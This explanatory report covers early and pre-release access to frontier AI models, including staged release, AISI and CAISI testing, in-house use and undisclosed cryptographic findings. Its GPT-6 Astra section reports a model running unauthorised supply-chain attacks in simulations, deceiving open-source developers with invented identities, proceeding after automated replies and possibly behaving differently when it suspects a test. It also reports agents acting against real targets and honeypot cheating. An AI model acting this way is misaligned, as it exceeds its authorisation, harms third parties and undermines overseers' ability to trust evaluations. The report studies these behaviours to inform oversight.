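# Early access to frontier AI models: who gets it, who decides, and what it does to power

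## What early access is and why developers and governments want it

Early access to an artificial intelligence (AI) model is any use of it by outsiders before the developer makes it generally available. It matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because they may do something new and dangerous. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic decided against general release and gave the model to a small number of partners for defensive security work. Less than three months later, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was offering its newest model only to customers whom the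 Trump administration had approved.

Both companies were practising staged release, in which a developer releases a model to successively larger groups instead of to everyone at once. The idea is older than these models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises a scheme by the researcher Solaiman that runs from a fully closed model, through staged release and access over the internet, to weights that anyone can download. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training produces, and whoever has them can run the model. With each step, the developer gives up some control in return for openness. Once a developer publishes the weights, making the model open-weight, it can no longer give anyone access before others.

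Four public bodies recur in this report. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which the British government set up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests models for that government. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, does similar work inside the Commerce Department. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence agency, now decides which models' cyber abilities pass a classified threshold, making them "covered frontier models". The Office of the National Cyber Director coordinates cyber policy from the White House. It was one of two White House offices that asked OpenAI to restrict its June model, according to the single source behind Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

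### One model, from training to release

Take an invented model, Heron, from an invented American developer. The dates are made up, but nearly every stage has a real counterpart.

| Date | Who can use Heron from this date | Kind of use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The team that trained it and the staff who check its safety | Checks only |
| 3 March | All the developer's staff | In-house use |
| 15 March | AISI, CAISI, the NSA and a few private testing groups | Testing access |
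| 14 April | Forty trusted partners, such as makers of operating systems, banks and grid operators | Working access, limited to finding and repairing software flaws |
| 12 May | Twenty-five business customers | Working access, for building Heron into their products |
| 26 May | Anyone with an account | General release |

Developers sometimes restrict a new model even among their own staff when training ends. Anthropic held its first such review, which lasted 24 hours, before letting staff use Mythos Preview, because it worried that the model might damage the company's own systems. OpenAI went further with GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company required the model to pass safety evaluations before staff could use it, then restricted its use for an initial period.

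In-house use, meaning the developer's use of its own model before any outsider has it, starts on 3 March for Heron, 84 days before the public gets the model. It falls outside the definition of early access because the users are insiders, but it gives the longest head start. In-house use of Mythos Preview began on 24 February, six weeks before the public announcement on 7 April, and the model was not released to the public then.

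An access window is the time between one group's first use of a model and the next group's. Heron's staff are the model's only users for 12 days. The window is 30 days for testers, 28 for trusted partners and 14 for business customers. A trusted partner is an organisation approved to receive a restricted model early, and under US policy the government helps choose these partners. Putting AISI on the same line as the American agencies is a simplification, because governments have argued over whether it should get the same access.

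Releases do not always move forward through these stages. Some stop partway or go backward. Mythos Preview stopped at the partner stage. In June 2026 Anthropic launched two successors, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and had to take both offline days later. General release does not give everyone the same access either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two products with identical weights. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which blocks certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those blocks for vetted people and organisations. This difference in access has no set end date for users Anthropic has not vetted.

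### Testing, working and being told

Heron's testers and its trusted partners may be typing into the same model, but they have it for different reasons. Testing access exists to measure what a model can do and how dangerous it is. Working access lets the holder use the model for its own tasks. CAISI is the clearest American example of a tester: in May 2026, in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, it reported more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on models that developers had not released. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is CAISI's parent body.)

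Advance notice is weaker than either, because the developer describes a coming model and its abilities but provides nothing to use. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI previewed its plans and the models' capabilities to the US government before launching GPT-5.6. Such notice gives officials time to prepare or object, and OpenAI did limit the launch at the government's request. But officials who receive only notice must rely on the developer's account of what the model can do.

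Testing a model is harder to separate from using it for real work than the definitions suggest. Suppose the NSA wants to know whether Heron can break into a popular phone. The natural test is to have Heron try, and if it succeeds, the agency has both a measurement and a working way into the phone. Some tests avoid this problem. When AISI examined GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release, it simulated the entire scenario, so no attack reached a real system (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). A tester that uses real software and also has an intelligence mission has a reason to keep what it finds.

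### The terms of a grant

Because of this overlap, the words "early access" settle very little until one knows the terms. Six of them matter.

The length of early access depends on which release it is measured from. Executive Order 14409, the basis of the US framework for reviewing models, allows the government access for up to 30 days. The order's text, printed in the Federal Register (2026) as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, counts those days back from release to "other trusted partners", though news reports have often described them as 30 days before public release. The public's wait can therefore be much longer. Other grants of early access have no end date.

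Most holders use the model through the developer's servers, which lets the developer enforce its rules, monitor use and cut users off. The researcher Shevlane named this arrangement structured access. A holder with the weights can run the model privately, retrain it and remove its safeguards without the developer's cooperation, and so can a thief who breaks into the holder's network. An intelligence agency that works through a company's servers may reveal its interests to the company, while a company that hands over weights has to trust the agency's security. CAISI's agreements provide for testing in classified settings, but it is unclear from the announcement whether developers deliver weights for that purpose.

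Which version of a model people get matters as much as which model they get. Ordinary users get one that refuses some requests, often with separate filters, called classifiers, that block others. Testers frequently get a reduced-safeguard version, which refuses less, because a refusal hides what the model can do. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) measured whether models could break into a well-defended practice network with no deliberately planted way in. The institute disabled the cyber safeguards and cautioned that the results do not describe the public product. Vetted working users may get a version somewhere in between, as with Mythos 5.1. Turning the safeguards off makes a copy more useful to testers, but also to anyone who steals it or uses it for other purposes.

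On paper, limits on use separate testing a model from using it for work. Anthropic's partners for Mythos Preview accepted terms that restricted their use of the model to cybersecurity. For the government's own access, Executive Order 14409 calls for "appropriate" requirements on use, confidentiality and nondisclosure, but leaves others to define them. Whether an agency that receives a model for review may also use it for its own work therefore depends largely on how "appropriate" is interpreted.

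A developer wants testers to keep its trade secrets, and everyone wants them to keep quiet about software flaws that haven't been fixed. The terms of testing can also be secret. The White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August 2026 without releasing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and still hadn't released it by mid-October.

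Last, access can be revoked, and not only by the party that granted it. A developer can close an account on its own servers at any time, but nobody can reliably revoke access to weights that have left those servers. In June 2026 the US government showed that it could also cut off access when it barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by withdrawing both models altogether. Two weeks later the government let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again.

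### Why anyone wants it

The oldest reason for early access is to find dangers before the public is exposed to them. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to outside groups, including government organisations, to test whether it could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also tested for harmful manipulation and for loss of control, the risk that people can no longer direct or stop a system. In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models had. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, but AISI published its finding on 28 September, so early testing does not guarantee early public warning. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, adds that developers can decline to take part in the American scheme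 and that the review may be too short to reveal the risks.

The argument for early access that did most to change policy in 2026 is that defenders need time to repair software. An AI model that finds software flaws is a dual-use technology, one with both civilian and military or harmful uses, because defenders and attackers can use it to find the same flaws. Defenders need longer to act on what they find. They have to write a correction, test it and get millions of users to install it, while an attacker needs only one machine that has not been updated. If both sides receive the model on the same day, the attacker has the advantage for the first weeks, so proponents argue that defenders should get it first. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) develops this argument into a general policy of "differential access", with three options for early access: open previews for all security developers, access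 for developers selected by the defensive needs they can serve, or near-total refusal with exceptions for the highest-priority sectors.

This is a good argument if the chosen defenders look after the software that matters, they finish their repairs inside the window, and attackers have nothing comparable in the meantime. The third condition is getting harder to meet. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, down from a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The 28 days given to Heron's partners would fit inside that gap, but a hospital that takes a year to update its machines would still be unprotected when comparable open-weight models came out.

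Defence departments and intelligence agencies have a plainer motive. They want to use the models. The Congressional Research Service describes a presidential memorandum of June 2026 that directs American security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced frontier models "broadly available" to their staff. This does not strictly require getting the models before anyone else, but an agency that already has a model for testing is well placed to keep it.

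Early access is also a commercial favour, which gets less attention in policy documents. A customer with a few weeks' head start can have its product ready on release day, and the developer gets bug reports and a favourable quotation for the announcement. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra quoted the company behind Devin, a coding agent, on how the model had performed in that company's internal tests, which it must have run before the release. Government approval has since become a similar favour. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership of the trusted partner programme as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America".

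### What could go wrong

If a place in the queue is worth that much, a short head start might turn into a lasting advantage. A bank that repairs its systems a month early gains some safety but probably little else. A software company that builds on a better model a month before its rivals may win customers for good, and it can use the revenue to pay for early access to the next model. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) makes a related argument about the rules, pointing out that the companies that had read the American framework were the big ones and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. How long these advantages outlast the early access period is an empirical question, but AISI's figure of 4 to 7 months is a reason to doubt that a lead in the model alone lasts long.

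A second danger is capture, in which a public body's decisions come to serve those it oversees or those who control it. AISI advertises "priority access to top models" to potential recruits. A testing body that depends on companies' goodwill for its staff, reputation and results has a reason not to annoy them. Pressure can also come from officials, who can reward friends and leave out critics when they help choose trusted partners. OpenAI went along with the June restrictions but said that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

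The remaining worry is friction between countries. The June directive sorted users by nationality, with no exception for allies. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, describes these measures as quietly moving the question of who may use frontier models out of open politics and into national security. The practical consequences are still unclear, partly because of the secrecy. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that outsiders could not establish whether the American framework prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. The answer matters to AISI because most of the strongest models it tests come from American companies.

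## The first users are the developers themselves

Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI showed more clearly what developers can do with such a period. They settled an old question in mathematics and found flaws in the encryption that protects the internet, using models that no outsider could access.

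The mathematical question concerned 3-SAT, a central problem in theoretical computer science. The problem is to decide whether n true-or-false variables can be set so that they satisfy every condition in a list, where each condition mentions three of the variables. Trying all the assignments takes 2ⁿ steps. Researchers had found faster methods, but in all of them the exponent grew in proportion to n, and under the Exponential Time Hypothesis no method could do better. On 16 October an internal Claude model found the core of a method that does, with no human input. Anthropic described the method that month in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), whose title means that the exponent grows more slowly than n. OpenAI published its own refutation of the hypothesis on 26 October.

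Outsiders had been able to use GPT-6 Astra since early September, although OpenAI at first kept its strongest cyber abilities for trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Anthropic released its next public flagship, Claude Fable 5.2, on 9 November, according to Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief* (2026). If Fable 5.2 is as good at mathematics as the internal model was, the public waited 24 days for that ability; otherwise it is still waiting. The theorem spread much faster than the model. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow.

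Anthropic released its next results in a more controlled way. On 30 November it published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods based on hard problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. These methods are the leading candidates for post-quantum cryptography, which should survive an attack by a future quantum computer. One paper describes a new quantum attack, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems.

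Several cryptographers saw the work on 16 November, two weeks before everyone else. They published the *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) for the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of outside experts, on the same day as the papers. The attack gets its advantage as n, one measure of the problem's size, grows. NIST's current standards fix n at 256 and add security by raising a different number, so the advantage does not carry over to them. The panel estimated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of what the attack needs against the smallest versions in use, but it expected others to improve the attack.

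The panel also asked AI companies to report what their models had tried, which systems had resisted, and how much effort each attempt had taken. Anyone can check a published attack, but when a model is used in-house, only the people with access to it know how hard it searched without finding one. A serious failed search is some of the best evidence that a cipher is sound.

### The weaknesses that nobody has named

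The other cryptographic findings are still secret. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. They did not name any algorithms. According to the companies, the weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public.

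Months earlier, in July, Anthropic had published two lesser attacks, found with Mythos Preview, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). One weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other worked against a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected systems in use. Meanwhile, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google were privately telling the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). They had not cracked it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

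The NSA's next request is disputed. On 3 December the New York Times reported that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team that coordinates with it (summarised in Faisal 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). Reuters then reported that Anthropic had been in a holding pattern since October, that Google had practically stopped in November, and that news of OpenAI's pause had come out on 30 November (summarised in Faisal 2026, *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*). VandeHei thought it unclear whether every company had complied. The NSA pushed back on the reports on 8 December (Barrett 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The accounts of a pause agree fairly well, but they rest on anonymous sources.

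On 2 December, the NSA, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. They added that these "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA separately told the operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods. Eight technology companies backed the government the same day.

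The NSA had not specified which systems were affected (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*), so outsiders had to guess. The privacy researcher Soghoian (2026) collected the clues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had been briefed, advised people to assume that the problem affected RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which protect most web traffic. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a popular cryptography library, inferred from the algorithms in the NSA's guidance that there might be an attack on common elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. If he is right, the danger is much nearer than any quantum attack.

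The public assessments do not show how serious the problem is. On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it had assessed the research reported by Anthropic and remained confident in its post-quantum standards, and it urged organisations to move to them faster. Soghoian pointed out that this seems to refer to the published lattice papers, which leaves the private findings without a public technical assessment from NIST. In Britain, National Cyber Security Centre officials confirmed that an undisclosed discovery affected cryptography in use but saw "no immediate threat", according to a report from The Register quoted in Tsai's (2026) *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*.

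### What the companies promised

In their joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI say they have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are strengthening safeguards on both commercial and internal models so that these do not help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They also commit to moving their own systems to post-quantum encryption by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

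That last commitment is probably the best public clue to how seriously the companies take what they found. It also shows one advantage of finding a flaw in-house, which is that the companies know which of their own systems to repair first, while a hospital or a small bank has only been told in general terms to act quickly.

The companies did not commit to a pause or say that one had happened. They also did not promise to publish the weaknesses by any date or to let outside experts examine them. They are withholding their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries, so nobody outside can work out how long staff knew about the weaknesses before the government did. They defended the research, saying that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act.

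For support they cited Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner whose work helped to found modern cryptography. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, separated two things that a pause runs together. She favours caution about disclosure, because people need time to assess and repair the systems affected. Slowing discovery is different, she argued, because cryptography earns trust by surviving open attack, and nobody can assume that a mathematical idea will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. (She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which her essay discloses.)

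Officials have an answer to this. VandeHei reported that intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work and use it to make its own progress, and China cannot steal a finding that nobody has made. This argument is weak if China's own models would soon make the same findings, because a pause would then delay defenders and deny China very little. If American internal models really are well ahead, a pause would keep some findings from China, at least until foreign models catch up.

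The NSA has reportedly gone further and drafted rules. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) described proposals for security clearances and for giving the agency a first look at findings. Industry leaders and independent experts objected that such controls would hurt national security (Geller, 2026, *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*). The first look deserves more suspicion than the clearances because the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, and it would get early access to discoveries without needing to use the model. Soghoian argued that the government's existing process for deciding whether to reveal a flaw or keep it for spying already favours secrecy.

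### How a model speeds up its own developer

A company can also use an unreleased model in its own research, where a lead might help it get further ahead. The model writes and debugs the code for experiments, runs many of them at once, and helps build the data and tests for its successor, which then does the same work better.

In August, Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased research version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic reported that the model first tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran 2,400 commands. The model did not prove the hypothesis in those sessions, but after producing 31 million tokens (the word fragments in which models write), it found a new lower bound, a partial result. An outsider could have paid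 for that much output from another model, but in August no outsider could buy access to this one.

Figures for ordinary work inside the companies are harder to interpret because most come from the companies themselves. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers for *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025). They said they used Claude in about 60% of their work and that it made them about 50% more productive. The answers are a year old, so AI use is probably at least that high today. They are also self-reported, so the productivity figure is only a rough estimate.

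More recent evidence points to faster progress without proving the cause. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), the evaluation group METR examined OpenAI's record of how well its models predict unseen text. It calculated that their prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. AI help with research would produce such a change, but so might other things, such as a few good human ideas. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method that matched a recent human one they hadn't seen. The better one, GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved only 15% of the human method's gain.

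There is also a limit to how much faster coding can speed up a project, because the rest of the work takes as long as before. If coding takes up half of a project and a model makes it five times faster, the whole project finishes only about 1.7 times faster. The gain grows as models take over choosing experiments and interpreting results, and outsiders can see very little of this shift.

### Should anyone oversee in-house use?

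In April 2025 Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, published the fullest early argument for governing how AI companies use their own models. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix et al., 2025) observed that the most advanced systems will be used first inside the companies that build them, where there was hardly any governance. It warned that a model with hidden aims could, while helping with AI research, pass those aims to its successors or weaken the checks on them. It also warned that a company whose research was speeding up in private could gain enormous power before governments or the public noticed.

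Their remedies were fairly modest. They proposed that companies extend their safety policies to internal use, set rules on which people and systems may use a model and for what, and create internal bodies to oversee that use. Companies would also give governments selected information and plan with them for emergencies.

The 2026 episode supports the premise. Before their release, internal models found weaknesses in cryptography already in use, so a safety rule that applied only from release would have come too late. The episode is weaker evidence for the fear of a secret takeoff, since the companies told the government, and they published the mathematics within weeks.

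One practical reply to Apollo is that developers use a model constantly while they are still training and testing it, so a rule that applied from first use would cover every half-finished version. A threshold of extensive use would avoid most of this problem, though companies would argue about where to set it. Another reply is that oversight would slow the testing that found the flaws. That is a good argument against licences but a poor one against reporting, because testing can continue while companies report.

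The objection about who receives the reports is harder to answer. A list of the strongest unreleased models would be valuable to thieves, and perhaps to the officials who hold it. In the cryptography case, the companies reported to the government, and within months they reportedly faced a request to stop and a proposal that the NSA see their findings first.

### What the law requires

California comes closest to Apollo's proposals. Under Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, the largest frontier developers must publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. The law exempts the summaries from public records requests,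 so the public does not see them.

The more detailed duty, to publish a report on each new model, applies only when a developer deploys the model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party. A model that only staff use therefore needs no such report. The cryptographic findings probably also fall outside the law's definition of catastrophic risk, because it covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, not mathematical weaknesses that researchers find and report.

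Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would bring it close to California's law. The amended version is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will then have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

Most of the duties that the European Union's AI Act sets for general-purpose models begin when a company places a model on the EU market, and Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before that point. The Act's preamble also excludes a company's own model when the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer that kept its best model for its own research would have a strong argument that these duties did not apply, however capable the model was.

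The federal government appears to learn more than it would under any of these laws. VandeHei reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows their release, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime.

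## Testing before release by the British and American institutes

Two civilian institutes, AISI in London and CAISI in Washington, do most of the publicly reported government testing. Both ask developers for new models before release and try to get the models to do dangerous things. They report the results to the developer and sometimes publish them. Neither has a legal right to the models, so both depend on companies to provide them voluntarily.

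### From a promise to a published test

In June 2023 Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the country early or priority access to their models for research and safety. That November he hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where a group of governments and AI companies agreed that governments should help test new models before and after release. Their statement was not legally binding and did not specify how long before release testers would get a model or what a developer would have to do about a bad result.

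In February 2024 AISI reported that it had begun testing models before release. Two months later Politico reported that most of the leading developers had still not given the institute that kind of access. Both reports could be accurate, since testing could begin with one cooperative developer. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before release was a nice idea but very hard to put into practice. One difficulty is that developers keep adjusting a model until shortly before release, so giving testers several weeks with the finished version would delay the release by that long. Testing an earlier version avoids the delay, but that version may differ from the one the public gets.

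Access improved later that year. The British and American institutes had agreed in April to test models jointly and to share research and access. On 19 November 2024 AISI published the results of their first joint pre-release test, of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and on 18 December those of the second, of OpenAI's o1. The reports came out 28 days after Anthropic released its model and 13 days after OpenAI released o1.

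Since then AISI has made separate arrangements with several companies. It signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025. In May 2026 it began working with Microsoft on testing dangerous abilities and the safeguards meant to contain them. It describes its security work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary collaboration.

AISI can test open-weight models without an agreement, but it gets them no earlier than attackers do. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that the model trailed the leading closed American models in cyber ability.

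### The American agreements

CAISI announced its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The agreements covered joint safety assessments and research into reducing risks (The Decoder, *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*). The Trump administration then gave the institute its present name, and many people expected it to shift from safety to speeding up AI.

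CAISI kept testing models, and a spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* described the two original partnerships as "ongoing" under updated memorandums. On 5 May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which gave it agreements with five of the main American developers, though not with Meta.

The announcements show a change in the agreements' purpose more clearly than a change in their terms. NIST said the renegotiated agreements reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. The agreements are meant to encourage companies to improve their products and to give the government a clear view of "the state of international AI competition". A test result can therefore serve both as a safety finding and as a measure of how far American companies are ahead of Chinese ones.

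CAISI is one of the testers that often get model versions with reduced safeguards. Its agreements also allow classified testing, which makes sense because testing whether a model could help design a nuclear weapon requires secret questions and answers. The results are then likely to be secret too. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, and the public has seen reports on only a small share of them.

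Axios reported that CAISI's director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, was pushed out after four days, shortly before the May announcement. Chris Fall replaced him.

### One test in full: GPT-6 Astra

Real accidents, including one of AISI's own, led to its test of GPT-6 Astra. In the summer of 2026, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, AI agents in a routine cyber evaluation took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately run the evaluation with access to the open internet and some safety filters off.

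Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were among the models that misbehaved in AISI's testing. AISI had authorised the agents to attack only a simulated network, and had given them internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It had not told them explicitly what they could and could not do online, and it named this as a possible cause of the misbehaviour. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol took two unauthorised actions while looking for a way into the network.

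AISI recreated this situation in an experiment with GPT-6 Astra. It gave the model a hard hacking exercise, told it that earlier attempts had failed, and made it look as if someone had left internet access on by accident. Other language models simulated every tool and website. AISI watched for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker corrupts software that the target relies on instead of attacking the target directly.

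The results appear in the system card that OpenAI published with the model. In 60 of 499 runs, about 12%, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise. It wrote malicious code and offered it to an open-source project, invented identities to deceive the project's developers, and in some cases made useful contributions first to win their trust. When AISI changed the instructions to rule out internet use more explicitly, the number fell to 2 in 500, or 0.4%.

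AISI also had the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. In the runs AISI examined because they were most likely to go wrong, the reasoning always mentioned the limits of the task, so ignorance of them is a poor explanation for these attacks. Astra tried to ask the user for permission in 81% of cases, and in 27% it went ahead after receiving only automated replies. Its reasoning sometimes identified those replies as automated.

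In its reasoning, Astra often raised the possibility that the scenario was a simulation, and sometimes correctly picked out mistakes in it. This makes the 12% hard to interpret, because if Astra attacks only when it has correctly worked out that nothing is real, the result is much weaker evidence about what it would do in the world. AISI replied that in earlier incidents, models from other companies had gone out of bounds after wrongly concluding that parts of a real environment were simulated. A model that attacks whenever it believes it is in a simulation could therefore attack in a real environment by mistake. AISI was still running follow-up experiments on this when the card came out.

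In a separate evaluation, AISI had Astra help with safety research inside a simulated AI company and looked for sabotage. It found none, and Astra very rarely refused to help.

OpenAI's own tests for similar behavior had been more reassuring. Before the release, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) described "honeypot" tests, in which a model with a very hard task could cheat by breaking into nearby systems. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to in 56% of runs, and Astra in none. In AISI's simulations, however, Astra made unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

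Both results can be right. OpenAI described Astra as far more likely than its predecessor to respect explicit restrictions, and AISI's 2 in 500 fits that. Astra did badly where the instructions left a gap. Ability may also have played a part, since a supply-chain attack takes many steps and a weaker model might give up before doing anything AISI would count. Either way, this is the best argument in the record for testing by outsiders, because AISI tried a situation missing from the developer's published tests and the model failed.

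The test's effect is less clear. OpenAI's account lists no change to the model in response, and the company released Astra the day it published the finding. Astra came with a monitoring system that checks its reasoning and actions and can halt a task that seems to go beyond the user's instructions. That should help with this kind of behaviour, but OpenAI adapted the system from one it already used internally, so the test may not have prompted it. An earlier test had a more visible effect. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day.

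OpenAI's account also omits the length of the test. The company did say that Apollo Research tested the same model for three days, and for two of them had fast access to a version that showed its reasoning. Elsewhere in the industry, outside reviewers have had from no time before release to more than 20 working days.

The day after AISI published its post in late September, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reported a rate more than twice the one in the card. The two figures probably come from different versions of the test or different ways of counting. Still, a customer who read only one would get a very different idea of the model from a customer who read only the other, which is a reason to be careful with any single percentage from a simulation.

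### Who can stop a release

The institutes have similar powers and quite different resources. The staff figure for AISI comes from AISI itself.

| | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Home | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | NIST, in the Commerce Department |
| Basis for testing closed models early | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |
| Early public money | £100 million, announced in 2023 for the taskforce that became AISI | Up to $10 million, approved by Congress in 2024 |
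| Technical staff | More than 100 | No figure in the May 2026 announcement; evaluators from other agencies can join its tests |
| Power to order a delay | None | None |

The funding figures are old and show only how the two institutes started out. AISI has grown quickly since then. It had just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024, and in February 2026 it announced that a single grant programme for research on making AI systems do what people intend had reached £27 million with help from partners. CAISI can draw on specialists elsewhere in the American government, including people who work on weapons, which may matter more than headcount for some tests.

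The American agreements are voluntary, as Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) described the earlier ones. AISI also cannot require companies to submit their models. In September, Jones's *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026) reported that Anthropic had released the model without giving it to AISI first, something the company had never done before. AISI's access can also depend on the US government, which asked American developers that autumn to withhold new models from Britain until release but had reversed the request by October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

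When a release slows down for safety reasons, the company usually makes that decision. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks because its own assessment showed that the model might reach the "Critical" level of cyber ability in the company's safety rules. In late September it cancelled the release of a newer version of Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation, according to Parks (2026), in *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*. AISI had published its findings on GPT-6 Astra, which concerned the same kind of failure, within a day of that report, though the timing may be a coincidence.

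The American government has slowed releases too, but CAISI did not make the June request to OpenAI. An institute with no veto can still matter if people with power listen to it, or if a company would rather fix a problem than have it published. Outsiders can check whether an institute published its findings, but not whether the findings had either effect.

### What testers know that others don't

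Unlike paying customers, the institutes see what a model can do with its safeguards off, and sometimes see its reasoning. They also see the models of several rival companies under the same conditions, which the companies themselves generally can't do before release.

AISI tests models with simulated attacks on corporate networks. One simulation, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps from first entry to final goal. AISI reported that GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. That version of Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. As The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* pointed out, these networks had no active defences, so the scores do not show that either model could break into a well-run company.

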